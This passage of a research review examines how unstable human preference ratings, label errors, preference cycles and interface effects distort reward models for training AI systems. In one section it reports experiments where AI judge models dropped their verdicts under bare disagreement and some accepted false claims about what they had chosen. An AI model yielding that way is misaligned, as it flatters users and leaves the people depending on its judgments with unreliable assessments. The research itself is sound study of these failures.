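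The researchers then trained a separate model on each session and used it to predict the participant's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs. Some disagreement was inevitable because each model was trained on only one session. To estimate how much, the researchers generated answers from a simulated participant who always followed the same rules. Models trained on different sessions of those answers agreed on 89% of pairs.

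Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the imaginary participant never picks at random. A real person who did so when two patients seemed about equal would also produce models that agreed less than 89% of the time, even if their priorities never changed.

They were also surprised that models of different people agreed on as many as 73% of pairs, only about six percentage points fewer than models of the same person. This comparison probably makes people look more alike than they are, because the models of different people each learned from all of a participant's sessions and so contained less error than the models of the same person, which each learned from one session.

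*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also repeats six kidney choices twice in every session. Comparing answers within a session helps separate momentary variation from drift, a lasting shift in the standard a person applies.

### Judging the same AI answer again

Most raters who produce training data compare chatbot answers, which could be easier or harder to judge consistently than transplant patients. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

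They preferred the same answer again in 51 of the 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". One would expect a difference in this direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgments, because the others seemed too inconsistent.

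Consistency also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then saw some pairs again after a delay, in reverse order. The paper reports that their ratings were highly stable. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality, since it doesn't require deciding what makes an answer good. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator scored AI-generated images again after six months. Her agreement with herself was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most changes were to a neighbouring score.

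In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored the same 250 texts for subjectivity twice. Each annotator's second scores agreed better with the other's second scores than with their own first scores. The researchers had picked many of the texts because the annotators disagreed strongly about them the first time. Some of that disagreement was probably accidental and would have shrunk on a second attempt anyway, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators had moved towards a shared standard.

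*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that unstable verdicts always come from a few hard cases that developers could find and set aside. One person labelled passages from three myths on three occasions, months apart, and often chose different labels. The disagreements were not concentrated in a few passages, and passages with three different labels were rarer than if the same number of disagreements had fallen at random. This is one person doing an unusual task, so it doesn't overturn the link between instability and close calls in the kidney studies.

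### Similar prompts and a 15-point gap

Few preference datasets show the same item to the same rater twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the score changes in these datasets.

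By this criterion, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The two PRISM rates could differ this much if a few people contributed many consistent pairs.

These rates do not measure how often people contradict themselves on identical items, because similar prompts can deserve different scores. In four of the seven pairs of prompts from PluriHarms, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the remaining three, which Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, people's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

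The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues report an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. Since 547 of those pairs differed by less than 15 points, the inconsistent ones would have to differ by almost 60 on average. But the 44 inconsistent pairs that were exact repeats, with the same prompt, response and AI model, differed by only 35 on average.

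The 44 exact repeats can't give a better rate, because the researchers selected them because their scores were at least 15 points apart. They are useful for studying why a person might give the same thing two very different scores.

### Four explanations for an inconsistent rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories, and propose tests to tell them apart.

| Category | What the rating reflects | Test | Example from PRISM | Share of the 44 |
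|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion at all | Show the identical item again later | A correct answer about the rules of an outdoor treasure hunt, scored 89 and 15 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 32% |
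| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a badly designed task | Reverse the order of the options | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 9% |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Compare with answers to related items | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 2% |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their earlier and later answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because they were asked. Ghafouri and colleagues cite later survey research in which the distribution of answers changed dramatically once people could say "I don't know".

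The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whichever considerations seem relevant. For example, people sometimes choose A over B when they compare the two directly, but give B the higher score when they rate each one separately. A constructed preference still shows which considerations a person cares about, but that person might weigh them differently tomorrow.

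A genuine preference should pass all the tests in the table, but so would the judgments of raters who disagree about what a word like "helpful" means, as long as each rater sticks to one meaning.

The tests are sensible, but the researchers did not use all of them to produce the percentages in the table. All 44 cases had already failed the repetition test, so that test could not separate them. The researchers instead judged whether each exchange gave a person any basis for having a preference. They report that every inconsistent rating of generic content, such as a greeting, was a non-attitude, but that follows largely from how they defined the category. A rater may well have an opinion about a greeting but rate it inconsistently out of boredom and carelessness.

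### What happens when the inconsistent raters go

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the overall result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

Filtering out the less consistent half would raise the overall mean rating by about 6.6 points. That is half the 13.2-point shift reported in their abstract, which is the difference between the means of the two halves.

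It is also unclear whether the filter removes unreliable raters or just lenient ones. Someone who scores every prompt near 100 will always count as consistent under the 15-point criterion, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can easily fail it. Consistent raters could therefore give higher harm ratings even if they were no more careful than the others. In that case, the 18.6% of verdicts that flipped did so partly because the filter removed people with a different view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

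### Reading an answer and hearing it

Developers could also reduce the effect of unstable verdicts by averaging over several raters. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, studied how many raters this takes. They used 100 conversations from PRISM, each with two possible AI responses. One group read the responses and another heard them in a synthetic voice, and everyone rated each response from 1 to 100. 94 people remained after exclusions.

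The researchers measured reliability, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses and not from the raters. For a single rater it was only 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. Averaging ratings from $k$ people raises reliability from $\rho$ to

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

With nine raters per response, this gives about 0.74 for text and 0.80 for audio, close to what the study found. An average can be reliable in this sense even if no individual rater is. The average estimates what the group thinks, which may be enough for a general-purpose assistant. But it can't show which judgments any one person would stand by, so it is little help to a system that should follow one person's values.

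Even when ratings were averaged, the text and audio groups preferred the same response in only 53 of the 100 conversations, about what chance would produce. Audio changed the preference in different directions for different conversations, rather than favouring one kind of response overall.

The readers and listeners were different people, so the result doesn't show that the same person would judge differently after switching from reading to listening. Some of the disagreement is probably noise too. The reliability figures describe ratings across all 200 responses, but the winner depends on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, which may be small. The two groups agreed more often when that difference was larger.

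### Is an unstable verdict just a weak preference?

A defender of standard reward modelling can accept most of these findings and reply that an unstable verdict accurately reflects a weak preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, picking one patient over another 86% of the time corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.8 between them.

The kidney studies support this defence, because people were almost perfectly stable on easy choices and less stable where their own priorities were nearly balanced. The defence also implies that developers should be careful about treating inconsistency as a sign of poor work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes that employers have raters label some items twice and base the raters' contracts partly on how often the labels match. The proposal allows for some honest disagreement, but a careful rater given close pairs would still look worse than a careless one given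 easy pairs.

A single repeat also reveals little about whether a particular verdict is firm. A rater who gives her usual answer 86% of the time has a 76% chance of giving the same answer twice and a 22% chance of giving the same answer ten times in a row.

The defence works less well when people can say how strong their preference is. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, someone who went from barely favouring killing one to save five to barely opposing it would move only two points on the rating scale. People who crossed the midpoint moved 3.6 points on average, so many of them must have expressed a fairly clear view at least once. Likewise, someone who calls an answer "much better" would presumably expect to prefer it again, yet participants did so only 74% of the time. By the formula above, people who give their usual answer about 85% of the time would produce that figure, although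 some participants may only have moved to "about the same".

These people may be ambivalent rather than nearly indifferent. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the political scientist John Zaller's view that people hold many conflicting considerations and answer according to the ones that come to mind. One day a person thinks mainly of the five who will die, and another day of the one she would have to kill, and she may feel strongly both times.

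A reward model trained on a person's choices can't distinguish ambivalence from indifference, because both can produce the same mixture of answers. The distinction matters when deciding whether to revisit a judgment. An ambivalent person might reach a settled view if she considered the reasons for each option together, whereas more reflection may not help someone who finds the options equally good.

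Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice of who gets the kidney matters to the patients even when it doesn't matter to the participant. The researchers therefore want models to represent when a participant is indifferent, so that a system doesn't treat the patient she happened to pick that day as the one she thinks should live.

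## What do inconsistent judgments do to a reward model's accuracy and calibration?

Training data doesn't distinguish a rater's mistakes from her considered judgments. The harm to a reward model depends on whether the mistakes are random. Random mistakes make the model's predictions less confident but mostly preserve its rankings, and collecting more labels helps. If the mistakes favour one kind of answer, they can reverse a ranking, and more labels then only make the model more confident in the wrong order.

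### Random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and each of her verdicts has the same probability $e$ of entering the data the wrong way round. A label for A can arise in two ways. Either she preferred A and the label is right, or she preferred B and the label is wrong. The probability of a label for A is therefore

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

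If $p$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.2, then $q$ is 0.74. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to many such labels learns a reward gap of $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or about 1.05, instead of about 2.2.

The order of the two answers survives, because

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If $e$ is below one half, $q$ is on the same side of one half as $p$. If $e$ equals one half, both labels are equally likely, whatever the value of $p$.

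Large gaps shrink by a greater proportion than small ones. The table shows the effect of a 20% error rate.

| True probability of preferring A | True gap | Share of labels for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |

The learned gap cannot exceed $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, so the model loses most of the difference between a better answer and an overwhelmingly better one.

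Other kinds of randomness are easier to undo than the uneven shrinkage in the table, which no single multiplier can reverse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates raters who become less sensitive to quality. Halving their sensitivity halves every reward gap, so a pair they would have judged correctly 90% of the time is now judged correctly 75% of the time. Halving every reward has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$, the weight that keeps it close to the starting model, so developers can compensate by halving $\beta$.

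More labels make up for random errors. When a preference is nearly even, a 20% error rate multiplies the number of labels needed to detect it by about $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8. In a simulation with 300,000 labels, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found the same scaling trend after random noise changed 33.6% of them, though the fit was slightly looser.

Experiments on language models also show a gradual decline in accuracy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench, where guessing scores about 0.5. The score was 0.80 when a quarter of the training labels were random, 0.76 when half were, 0.72 when three quarters were, and 0.53 when all were. Some random labels are correct by chance, so the share of wrong labels was smaller than the share of random ones. Accuracy can also understate the damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that swapping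 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, while the reward gaps shrank.

### A ceiling on measured agreement

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they held back from training, and these contain errors too. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a model that predicted every underlying verdict perfectly would match only 80% of them. A real reward model can't match even 80% on the pair above, because it can't predict when the rater will depart from her usual choice. It can match at most 74% of the labels, by always picking A.

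The ceiling can still be higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time. If they shared the same underlying verdicts and disagreed only through independent random errors, each with error rate $e$, two of them would agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, which is 0.73 when $e$ is about 0.16. A perfect model would then match about 84% of their labels, because comparing it with a rater involves one person's errors instead of two people's.

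The same arithmetic can test claims about how noisy a dataset is. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, are noisy. If these were all random flips, no model could match more than about 61% of the labels. But an ordinary reward model that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained for *Distributional Preference Learning* matched 72.6% of the labels in the helpfulness test set. Either the helpfulness labels are much cleaner than the rest, or much of the estimated noise isn't random error.

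### Errors in one direction

Suppose that raters truly prefer A 60% of the time, but a quarter of the verdicts for A are recorded as verdicts for B, and no errors go the other way. A's share falls to $0.60 \times 0.75$, or 45%. The true gap of 0.41 in A's favour becomes a learned gap of 0.20 in B's favour, so the order reverses even though only 15% of the labels are wrong, fewer than in the example of random errors.

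Collecting more data doesn't fix this. With 100 labels, A would still win a majority by luck about 13% of the time, but with 1,000 it almost never would.

Errors like these can come from raters missing the same thing. In the headache example, several raters might skim past the line about the fall and choose the kinder answer. Xing (2026) models this possibility in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. The log odds that a rater picks A are

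$$\ell = d + a\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward she would see if she considered everything relevant, $a$ is how much attention she gives to that difference, and $d$ is the pull of other features, such as length or position on the screen. If $\Delta$ is 1 in A's favour but $a$ is 0.5 and $d$ is −0.8, the log odds are −0.3 and most verdicts go to B.

Without such a pull, raters who pay little attention split almost evenly between the two answers. A comparison can therefore look close because the answers are about equally good, or because the important difference is hard to notice. The Bradley-Terry model gives both cases a small reward gap. Xing argues that the second case matters more for safety, since raters most need to catch fluent answers with subtle errors.

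Xing also shows that extra labels compensate poorly for inattention. When $d$ is zero, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows roughly with $1/a^2$, so halving attention quadruples it. If raters ignore the difference completely, no number of labels is enough. No statistical method can recover $\Delta$ from the labels alone, because they depend only on the total $d + a\Delta$, and many combinations of $d$, $a$ and $\Delta$ give the same total.

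### Preference cycles

Bradley-Terry rewards can't reproduce a preference cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose raters make each of those choices 70% of the time. The reward differences around the cycle must add up to zero, but the log odds of the three choices add up to $3 \times 0.85$, or about 2.5.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model instead ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. Here each answer wins 70% of comparisons against one rival and 30% against the other, so all three tie and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

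A calibration check could miss this failure. If the answers appear in random order on the screen, the left one wins half of all comparisons, as the model predicts. The model is therefore calibrated on average, even though its prediction for every pair is wrong by 20 percentage points.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the result also depends on which pairs developers collect. If the data contain no comparisons between C and A, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts that raters will choose A over C 84% of the time, but they actually do so 30% of the time.

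Averaging over opponents can produce the wrong order even when there is no cycle and the majority of raters is right about every pair. In an example based on Xing's, A is the best answer, B is second and C is third. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's faults are obvious next to B but harder to see next to A. On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, so B gets the highest reward.

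Pooled data can contain a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

### How common are cycles?

Counting cycles when each pair is judged only once gives little evidence of cyclic preferences, because random slips also produce cycles. A rater who has a clear order in mind and follows it in 90% of her verdicts will produce a cycle in 9% of triples if her slips are independent, compared with 25% for someone who tosses a coin for each pair. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of triples judged by GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random slips alone could explain all three rates, and the judges were AI models rather than people.

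Xing's evidence comes from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two AI models. Xing excluded ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, leaving 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Xing found that no set of scores could reproduce 4.2% of the variation in log odds, whereas sampling noise would produce 2.5% on average if a single score per model explained the votes. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

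So a single score doesn't quite fit these votes, but the misfit is small, and the evidence for it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The misfit may arise because the votes combine many people and many prompts, as Xing notes, and so can conflict in the way Condorcet described. Misclicks could also contribute. With a 20% error rate, true gaps of 2.2 between A and B and between B and C each shrink to 1.05, while the gap of 4.4 between A and C shrinks to 1.34. The gaps no longer add up, even though nobody's preferences form a cycle.

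Some reward models can represent cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score, and computes the preference between two answers from both lists. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with an ordinary reward, so that one part of the model ranks answers overall and the other captures cycles. When both models started from a small language model, its best version scored 57.6% on RewardBench 2, against 55.9% for a Bradley-Terry model. With a larger language model, the scores were 71.0% and 70.1%.

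These gains are weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic. Removing one component from a version of the larger model raised its score by 0.6 points, so differences below a point may be due to chance. Both papers' direct tests also used artificial cycles, which the researchers constructed from ratings on different criteria, for example by using honesty to compare A with B and helpfulness to compare B with C.

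If preferences do form a cycle, a better reward model doesn't determine which answer the policy should give. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) discusses training the policy towards a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. For the 70% cycle, the policy would give each answer a third of the time.

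### How one score can hide two groups

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a verdict but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Wealthier students would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. If 80% of users are wealthier, the model learns to score responses that mention the grants about 1.4 lower than those that don't. The gap would be the same whether the information mildly bored the wealthier users or greatly upset them, and whether it was useful or essential to everyone else.

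The loss of intensity is hard to avoid. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many it receives. Losing intensity isn't always a disadvantage, since a method that gave it full weight could let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

Pooling can also overrule a majority. *Jackpot!* (2025) simulated a population in which two fifths of people rank three options in the order R, G, B and three fifths rank them B, R, G. B beats each rival 60% of the time, but R has a higher average win rate, 70%, because it beats G every time and B 40% of the time. The simulated policy almost always chose R. Without G, B would have had the higher reward. Choosing R is defensible because nobody ranks it last, but whether R or B wins shouldn't depend on whether developers include an option that nobody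 ranks first.

HH-RLHF has a known hidden context, because raters judged helpfulness in one half of the data and harmlessness in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then compared how the models scored safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4%, and the combined model 25%. Raters in both halves may have followed their instructions perfectly, but the combined model had no information about which instructions applied.

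Anonymous pairwise comparisons may not show what the groups are. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly. Every pair would also split evenly in a second population where half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Yet everyone in the first population puts B in the middle, and everyone in the second puts A there. Asking people to rank all three would reveal the difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that identifying the mixture of preferences requires rankings of at least three answers.

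### Calibrated to what?

In the first example, a model that predicts 0.74 is calibrated to the recorded labels but underconfident about the rater's verdicts, because she chooses A 90% of the time. If she would always choose A after thinking it over, the right prediction of her settled verdict is close to 1. If the aim is to describe a population, the right prediction is the share of people who prefer A, which her labels can't show.

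These targets can conflict even without any errors. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) describes a case in which 60% of people choose one label and 40% choose another. A model that predicts the majority label with complete confidence has no calibration error if the majority label counts as the truth, but it overstates the share of people who chose that label by 40 percentage points.

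Researchers can adjust a model's probabilities after training, but they still have to choose what those probabilities should match. *How Humans Help LLMs* sorts predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the frequency observed in its bin, which brought predicted and observed probabilities closer together on two datasets. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied a classifier of how severe cyberbullying comments are. Dividing its output scores by one number, fitted to majority labels, closed about half the gap between its predictions and the spread of annotators' labels, without using data on how annotators had split. This method corrects general overconfidence, but not the model's mistakes about which comments divide people.

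It is also hard to measure how well a model predicts a population's judgments when there are few labels. With five labels per comment, the observed split can only be a multiple of 20%, so a model that correctly predicted 70% would appear wrong every time. Measurement is even harder in contested cases. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between one reward model's scores and human preference ratings of AI answers was 0.25 across all cases and 0.11 among the 65% with the most disagreement. The model may have done worse on contested cases, but the average human ratings used to judge it were probably less reliable there too.

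*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a set of models explicitly meant to reflect the population's preferences. The set is calibrated if the share of models that score response A above response B matches the share of people who prefer A. If 60% of people prefer A, for example, 60% of the models should score A higher. The paper proves that a fairly small set can come close to the right share on average, although finding a perfectly calibrated set can be computationally hard.

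### What each remedy can correct

*Losses that assume an error rate* can correct random flips. They model the probability that a label favors A as $e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $e$ is the error rate. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers is this formula with $e$ set to 0.05. If the true rate is 0.2 and the developers know it, they recover the original preference, since $(0.74 - 0.2)/0.6$ is 0.9. If they assume 0.1, they get 0.8. They can't tell which rate is right from the labels on this pair, because a true preference of 0.74 with no errors would look the same. If the error rate is the same for every pair, easy pairs can limit it. When 95% of the labels on some pair favor the same response, the rate can't be above 5%.

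The rate probably isn't constant, since people slip more often on difficult pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its content. This is more realistic, but it lets the model fit the same labels in more ways. The method also assumes that a Bradley-Terry preference existed before the flip, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that richer noise models can handle non-attitudes.

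*Reward models that output distributions* can show that an answer divides people, but they can't show who is right. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of possible rewards for each answer. On HH-RLHF, their measure of how much of the variation the answer itself explains fell from 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness to 0.53 for the combined data, so the model detected the mixture without labels identifying it. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13% in the best version, compared with 25% for the ordinary model, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. Without this cautious scoring, the new models did worse than the ordinary one, at 31% and 32%.

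The width of the range has no absolute meaning if the model learns from comparisons alone. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every average reward and every spread leaves all predicted choices unchanged. To fix the scale, they add two labels that say whether an answer clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of ratings clear the low bar and 50% clear the high one, the average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If only 69% clear the low bar, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. They report better results on four datasets, but they took the labels from other reward models and AI judges, so those systems' mistakes can carry over.

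A bell curve also can't distinguish two opposed camps from one group with widely scattered views. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows several peaks and finds them more often for answers on which raters disagree strongly.

*Repeated labels* reduce random error. If each label is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three independent labels is wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of five about 6%. But repetition worsens errors that lean in one direction. In the example where A's share fell from 60% to 45%, a single label favours A 45% of the time, but the majority of five favours A only 41% of the time.

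*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when many people label the same item, a model should be trained on the distribution of their labels instead of the majority label. This preserves disagreement among the labelers, along with any mistakes they share.

Xing suggests recording how long raters take, because the time can contain information that the choice doesn't. In an earlier experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times may also help identify close calls in preference data. They seem less useful for hidden differences, since a rater who doesn't notice an error may choose the wrong answer quickly.

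*An option to abstain* could keep out labels that don't reflect an opinion. The survey findings on "I don't know" options suggest that it would change the data, but they don't show that it would improve a reward model. Developers would also need to separate "no opinion" from "equally good". On Chatbot Arena, 31% of votes were ties. Counting ties as half a win for each side pulls every gap towards zero, while dropping them removes information about which answers are equal. Abstaining can't prevent errors that raters don't notice, because a rater who missed the line about the fall has no reason to abstain.

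Correcting errors that run in one direction requires information from outside the original labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human-verified labels to find groups of conflicting labels, which it then corrects or gives less weight. In the simple example, if careful rechecking shows that a quarter of the verdicts for A became labels for B, dividing A's 45% by 0.75 restores the true 60%. But if the people rechecking skim past the same line, they will confirm the mistake.

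## How far can wording, interface and AI assistance change a rater's verdict?

*Aligning to Illusions* tested whether raters would notice if the response they had rejected was presented as the one they chose. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the comparisons, they saw a single response on a new page under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. For each person, four of these pages showed the rejected response.

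Participants pointed out the mistake in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never did. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. In the original experiments, people chose between faces and caught 13% of swaps. In later experiments about moral and political attitudes, they caught between a third and a half.

In 21% of trials, participants praised something that only the swapped-in response contained. One participant had chosen a response that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, but then defended a response that called Lucifer a planet, describing it as "specific and accurate". In 34.5% of trials, participants described the response they had actually chosen, perhaps because they wrote from memory without rereading the page. In another 35.5%, they wrote something too vague to match to either response, such as "Good response.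 I like it".

Nine participants never mentioned a swap during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. *Aligning to Illusions* argues that this silent noticing makes no difference to training, because annotation platforms collect raters' labels but not their suspicions. That is true once a platform has recorded the wrong label, but whether raters noticed affects which remedies could work. A button marked "I didn't choose this" might help a rater who noticed and felt awkward about complaining, but it wouldn't help one who never noticed.

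The 9% figure is not evidence that the swaps changed anyone's original verdict, because every rater clicked on an answer before the swap, and a normal platform records that click. The experiment shows that raters would miss most recording errors, even while explaining their choices. One such error, a scoring bug in the widely used preference dataset UltraFeedback, went unnoticed for months, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. The experiment also shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence that a rater holds the verdict she is defending.

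Participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%, so many of the comparisons were probably close. Someone who formed a preference on the spot has little to compare a swapped answer with.

The display can also affect a verdict before the rater gives it. *Aligning to Illusions* recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who found that simple changes to wording or display shift raters' preferences in RLHF.

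### AI judges under the same test

Using AI models as judges may not avoid these problems. *Aligning to Illusions* tested 15 models on 200 pairs of responses each. After a model had chosen a response and explained why, the researcher calmly told it that it had chosen the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

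The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. When that answer gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also got significantly worse, but six still caught nearly every false account.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. The researcher correctly stated which response the model had chosen, said the other one was much better, and suggested the model reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. The researcher offered no argument, so the models had little reason to change their verdicts except that somebody disagreed. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

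### How many swapped labels can a reward model absorb?

*Aligning to Illusions* measured how much wrong labels damage reward models by training them on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs. It tracked the *reward margin*, the average amount by which a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one on test data.

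The paper summarises the results with the ED50, which in drug research can mean the dose that produces half of a drug's full effect. Here it is the share of swapped labels at which the margin falls to half its original size. It was 16.3% for a model with 86 million parameters and 32.6% for one with 2 billion.

The higher figure is surprising because random errors at a rate $e$ shrink even small reward gaps to $1-2e$ of their size, so the margin should halve by the time $e$ reaches 25%. The larger model may have been further from an ideal fit, or the estimate may be imprecise because it comes from a curve through only five swap rates.

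Accuracy was a poor indicator of the damage. With 30% of labels swapped, it fell by 4.5 percentage points, although the smaller model ranked 20% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. With 50% swapped, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 responses worked no better than picking at random, as one would expect when the labels carry no information about which response is better.

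Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins also nearly eliminated the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. That is a serious problem if raters are easiest to influence on close calls. The study's evidence for this comes from the AI judges, which accepted false accounts more often when they had disagreed with the human label. The label-swapping experiment doesn't show how often influencing human raters produces wrong labels.

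### Correcting an AI's suggestions

Many annotation projects now ask people to check labels that an AI system has filled in. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that was described as the AI's but had been chosen by the researchers. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

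People caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. As a result, they rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. The extra work therefore seems to have changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number.

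Bonuses for accuracy had no clear effect. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI beforehand, those who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the study can't show whether the suggestions helped overall.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, compared how people labelled subjective tasks with and without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not save time, but they made annotators more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade the model, its score for some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who did this by accident could easily mistake the strong agreement between people and the model for evidence that the model was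 right.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

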